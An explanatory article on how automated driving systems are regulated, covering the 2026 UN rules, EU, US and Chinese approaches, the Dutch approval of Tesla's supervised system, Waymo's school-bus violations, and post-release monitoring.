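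Press reports disagree about when the rules take effect. WAM says in "roughly one month", but François Guichard, secretary of the UNECE working party behind the proposal, told AFP he expected January 2027 (The Korea Herald, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). January is the credible date for countries in the UN's 1958 vehicle agreement, because it gives them six months to object to a new regulation.

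The forum adopted an identical text under a second agreement, from 1998, which includes the United States, Canada and China. Countries that voted for it under this agreement have to pass it through their own lawmaking, so no common date applies to them. The 1998 agreement also lacks the mutual recognition of the 1958 agreement, under which a car approved in one country can go on sale in the others without further checks.

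Stefano Ammirati of the motoring federation FIA calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework rather than a "definitive validation" of the technology (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*). Much depends on the quality of the audit. GlobalAutoRegs describes a draft guide that explains simulator credibility, safety cases and the events that manufacturers must report, but it adds no new obligations. Two authorities could therefore accept rather different evidence for the same car.

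### Europe, the United States and China

The European Union has had its own approval rules for automated driving since 2022. Regulation 2022/1426 also requires a safety management system, scenario tests and reporting from the road. Unlike the UN rules, it gives an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation, though manufacturers may justify another measure. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit would take about 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years of driving 100 cars day and night. Developers can therefore use the figure to guide a safety case, but they cannot confirm it by driving before release.

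In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the authorities check them once they are in use. NHTSA plans to test behavioural competencies, the things a driver must be able to do, such as yielding to a pedestrian or passing through a work zone. These tests would give outsiders a clear result, which a confidential safety case doesn't. Developers could train for the tests, as they can for CARLA's public routes, so NHTSA would need to vary the details or keep some scenarios secret until the test.

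China is combining the two approaches. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that mandatory national standards will add more detailed requirements to the UN text. They will apply to Level 3 systems, which drive themselves but may ask a human to take over, and Level 4 systems, which need no human within their domain. Manufacturers will also have to do more to train and inform users. 王 (2026) reported in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* that the standard was going through approval after the government finished drafting it in June, and that it includes standardised test scenarios. These make manufacturers easier to compare, but a safety case still has to cover the hazards they leave out.

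### The Dutch approval of Tesla's supervised system

The UN's June rules don't apply to systems that a human supervises. In April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved one such system, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches with hands off the wheel. Tesla describes the design as end-to-end. The approval is the most detailed public example of a regulator accepting such a system, but it can't support a claim about unsupervised driving.

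Tesla published its evidence as *Article 39*, named after the EU procedure for technology that existing rules don't allow. The company asked for exemptions from the UN rules for driver assistance so that the car could start manoeuvres without a request to hold the wheel, corner faster than the limit on sideways acceleration allows, and sometimes exceed the speed limit to match traffic. Tesla argues that a network which learned from human driving and chooses paths by "continuous probabilistic optimization" doesn't fit deterministic rules.

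That argument is only partly convincing. It explains why no engineer can point to the rule behind a particular lane change, but ordinary code around a network can still enforce limits on speed and sideways acceleration, because those limits apply to the car's motion.

| Evidence | Reported result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| North American customers | 40% to 69% fewer major collisions than Teslas driven manually with active safety features | Drivers choose when to use the system |
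| Tesla's engineers in eight European countries | No collisions caused by the system in 793,000 miles | Tesla decided which collisions the system caused |
| Fixed routes in six European cities | No safety-critical events in over 230,000 scenario tests | Chosen routes, with supervision |
| Dutch customers, April to June 2026 | No "relevant incidents" in about 24 million kilometres | No published definition of "relevant" |

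The first three results come from Tesla and the last from RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet comparisons don't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. If drivers switch the system off in heavy snow, crashes in those conditions are counted under manual driving. The European test distance is also short, so even if the reported zero included every collision, the true rate could be as high as 3.8 per million miles.

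RDW tested Tesla's system for over 18 months, with more than 1,000 runs and more than 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, and reviewed data from 1.8 million kilometres in Europe. Its own experts also checked how Tesla collected and analysed the data. RDW's main argument is that the system is "at least as safe" as other assistance systems because the car monitors the driver continuously and strictly. An RDW explanation from the time of the approval had called it "safer".

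Both the authority and the company therefore rest the case on the human and the machine together. Tesla even calls it a mischaracterisation to judge the system only by how well it performs manoeuvres. Given this position, it looks odd that Tesla requested an exemption to let the car start manoeuvres even after a warning to an inattentive driver. Tesla supported the request with the finding that only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes in North America followed such a warning within seven seconds, but that is still almost 13 million lane changes.

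### The objections

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation in Brussels, wrote to the European Commission on 30 April 2026. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026) cites research that found no convincing evidence that assisted driving improves safety beyond what automatic emergency braking and other crash-avoidance technology already required by EU law provide. RDW's comparison with other assistance systems doesn't answer this, because a system can be as safe as its competitors and still prevent no additional crashes. RDW and ETSC are partly arguing about different baselines.

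ETSC also points to American investigations into the system running red lights and failing to warn drivers when glare or something else impairs its cameras. On 31 March, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American crash investigator, found that overreliance on assisted driving had contributed to two fatal crashes. ETSC asks how RDW assessed the risk of drivers becoming overreliant over months of ordinary use. Eighteen months of testing don't necessarily answer this, because a professional tester is looking for faults, while a commuter may stop expecting any after 200 uneventful trips.

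RDW says that the European and American versions of the software aren't directly comparable. If so, the American failures may not occur in Europe, but the low collision rates from North America may not carry over either, and those rates come from by far the largest body of data in Tesla's submission. An assessor has to treat the favourable and unfavourable American evidence alike.

In June, Reuters reported that Tesla had given European regulators misleading safety data. According to Clubic's *Tesla met la pression sur les régulateurs européens*, which summarises later Reuters reporting, Tesla's claim to be seven or ten times safer than the average car relied on an unequal comparison. Tesla counted only crashes in which an airbag deployed for its own system, but compared them with all crashes in federal statistics that required a tow truck, a broader category. The Dutch regulator, RDW, denied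 that Tesla had misled it, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026). RDW says it compared cars driven in Europe with and without the system.

Both accounts can be true, because the American figures may have been misleading even if RDW did not base its decision on them. But Tesla's European study has problems too. Seven road-safety researchers examined it for Reuters, and none found proof that the system saves lives. The study compares cars supervised by Tesla's engineers with cars driven by ordinary owners, and it uses proxies for crashes, such as harsh braking, indicator use and horn use. RDW may have better data, but it says commercial confidentiality prevents it from publishing everything. It could still publish its definition of a relevant incident, the number of incidents of each type and the distance driven with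 the system on, without revealing how the network works.

Nordic officials questioned the operating conditions. ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* quotes a Finnish official who asked whether Tesla really meant to allow hands-free driving on icy roads at 80 kilometres per hour. Others asked how the system would handle moose. Driving on Dutch roads provides little evidence on either question, but an EU-wide approval would also apply in Lapland.

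The dispute has already changed the product. In November, RDW approved a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving, and a cut from 50% to 10% in how far above the speed limit drivers can set the car to go. On a French motorway, that lowers the theoretical maximum from 195 to 143 kilometres per hour, according to Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026). The regulator also required hands on the wheel above 130 kilometres per hour, San Vicente reported in *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD* (2026). RDW treated the name and speed changes as minor and kept the approval valid after checking how the car behaved with them. That is reasonable for a capped setting, because an engineer can predict its effect, but the same reasoning wouldn't justify treating a retrained network as a minor change.

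In early December 2026, about a dozen countries had accepted the Dutch approval, and an EU vote was possible on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). EU approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU population. A rejection would also end the national approvals, according to ecomento's *EU verschiebt Beratungen über Zulassung von Teslas Fahrassistenzsystem* (2026).

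### Finding failures after release

Monitoring matters because even a good safety case omits some hazards. Waymo's driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, yet they repeatedly passed stopped school buses. In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. In Austin, where cameras on school buses record such violations, the school district counted 19 by Waymo's cars that autumn.

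At least five of these violations happened after Waymo had told the district about software changes meant to solve the problem. Waymo filed a recall in December, which consisted of another software update. More violations followed, and the NTSB began its own investigation in January 2026.

A crash rate would not have revealed this fault, because a car can pass many school buses illegally before it hits a child. The safety case needs a separate claim about school buses and a way to count violations. Cameras on the buses recorded the Austin violations, so an assessor should ask what share of them Waymo's own monitoring had found. A low share would cast doubt on Waymo's counts of other violations too.

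The violations after the first update also show that its validation was inadequate. To show with 95% confidence that a car now fails in fewer than one of every 100 encounters with a stopped bus, the developer needs about 300 varied encounters without a failure. These encounters should include buses seen from behind, buses seen from oncoming lanes, and buses partly hidden by other cars. Replaying the 19 known violations can show that the update fixes those scenes, but gives little evidence of how the car will behave in new ones.

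Waymo also issued a recall over work zones in 2026. Work zones can appear overnight on streets that a company has mapped and driven thousands of times, so evidence from earlier driving there soon goes out of date. None of this by itself shows a fault in end-to-end design, because Waymo's service includes much more than its learned models, and a fully modular car could fail in the same way if its engineers had overlooked a rule about school buses.

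Europe also has no equivalent of the NTSB, so it is unclear who would independently investigate a serious crash involving Tesla's system (ETSC, 2026). RDW has increased reporting on the system from yearly to monthly. When a Swiss representative asked whether RDW would also analyse the data for other countries that adopt its approval, RDW replied that it would contact a country's authorities if a situation arose there. That arrangement could miss a pattern spread across countries, such as one minor event in each of ten.

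### Is the public part of the test?

In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) regards this reliance on monitoring as a basic feature of European approval. He examines how Regulation 2022/1426 deals with driving systems whose behaviour nobody can fully inspect or verify in a laboratory. The regulation restricts where the cars drive, requires tests of the whole system's behaviour, and moves part of the testing onto public roads and past the point of sale. He argues that this makes the public subjects of a continuing experiment and that approval never resolves the uncertainty about the risks.

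The statistics support his description. If it takes 30 million hours to confirm the EU's suggested death rate, the cars will drive most of those hours after approval. The UN rules emphasize monitoring, so they also rely on evidence gathered after approval. Pedestrians don't agree to take part and, unlike passengers, may gain nothing from the service.

The criticism is weaker as an argument against approval. New drivers also learn on public roads, and regulators discover some faults in conventional cars only after sale. Refusing every system with unresolved risk would mean keeping human drivers, whose risk is well known and considerable. Unlike a novice's mistake, however, a fault in a network can affect every car that runs it.

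The size of the first release therefore matters a great deal. Suppose a policy has driven two million kilometres without an injury collision. Its true rate could still be 1.5 per million kilometres. At that rate, twenty cars that each drive 200 kilometres a day for three months would cover 360,000 kilometres and cause about 0.5 injury collisions on average. A fleet that covers 24 million kilometres before anyone reviews the data would cause 36 on average.

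An approval can tie each increase in fleet size to a fixed amount of evidence and state beforehand which events will take the cars off the road. Regulators would also need to publish counts of these events and have someone independent of both the manufacturer and the approving authority investigate serious crashes. The public would still bear some of the risk, but outsiders could check whether it was shrinking.
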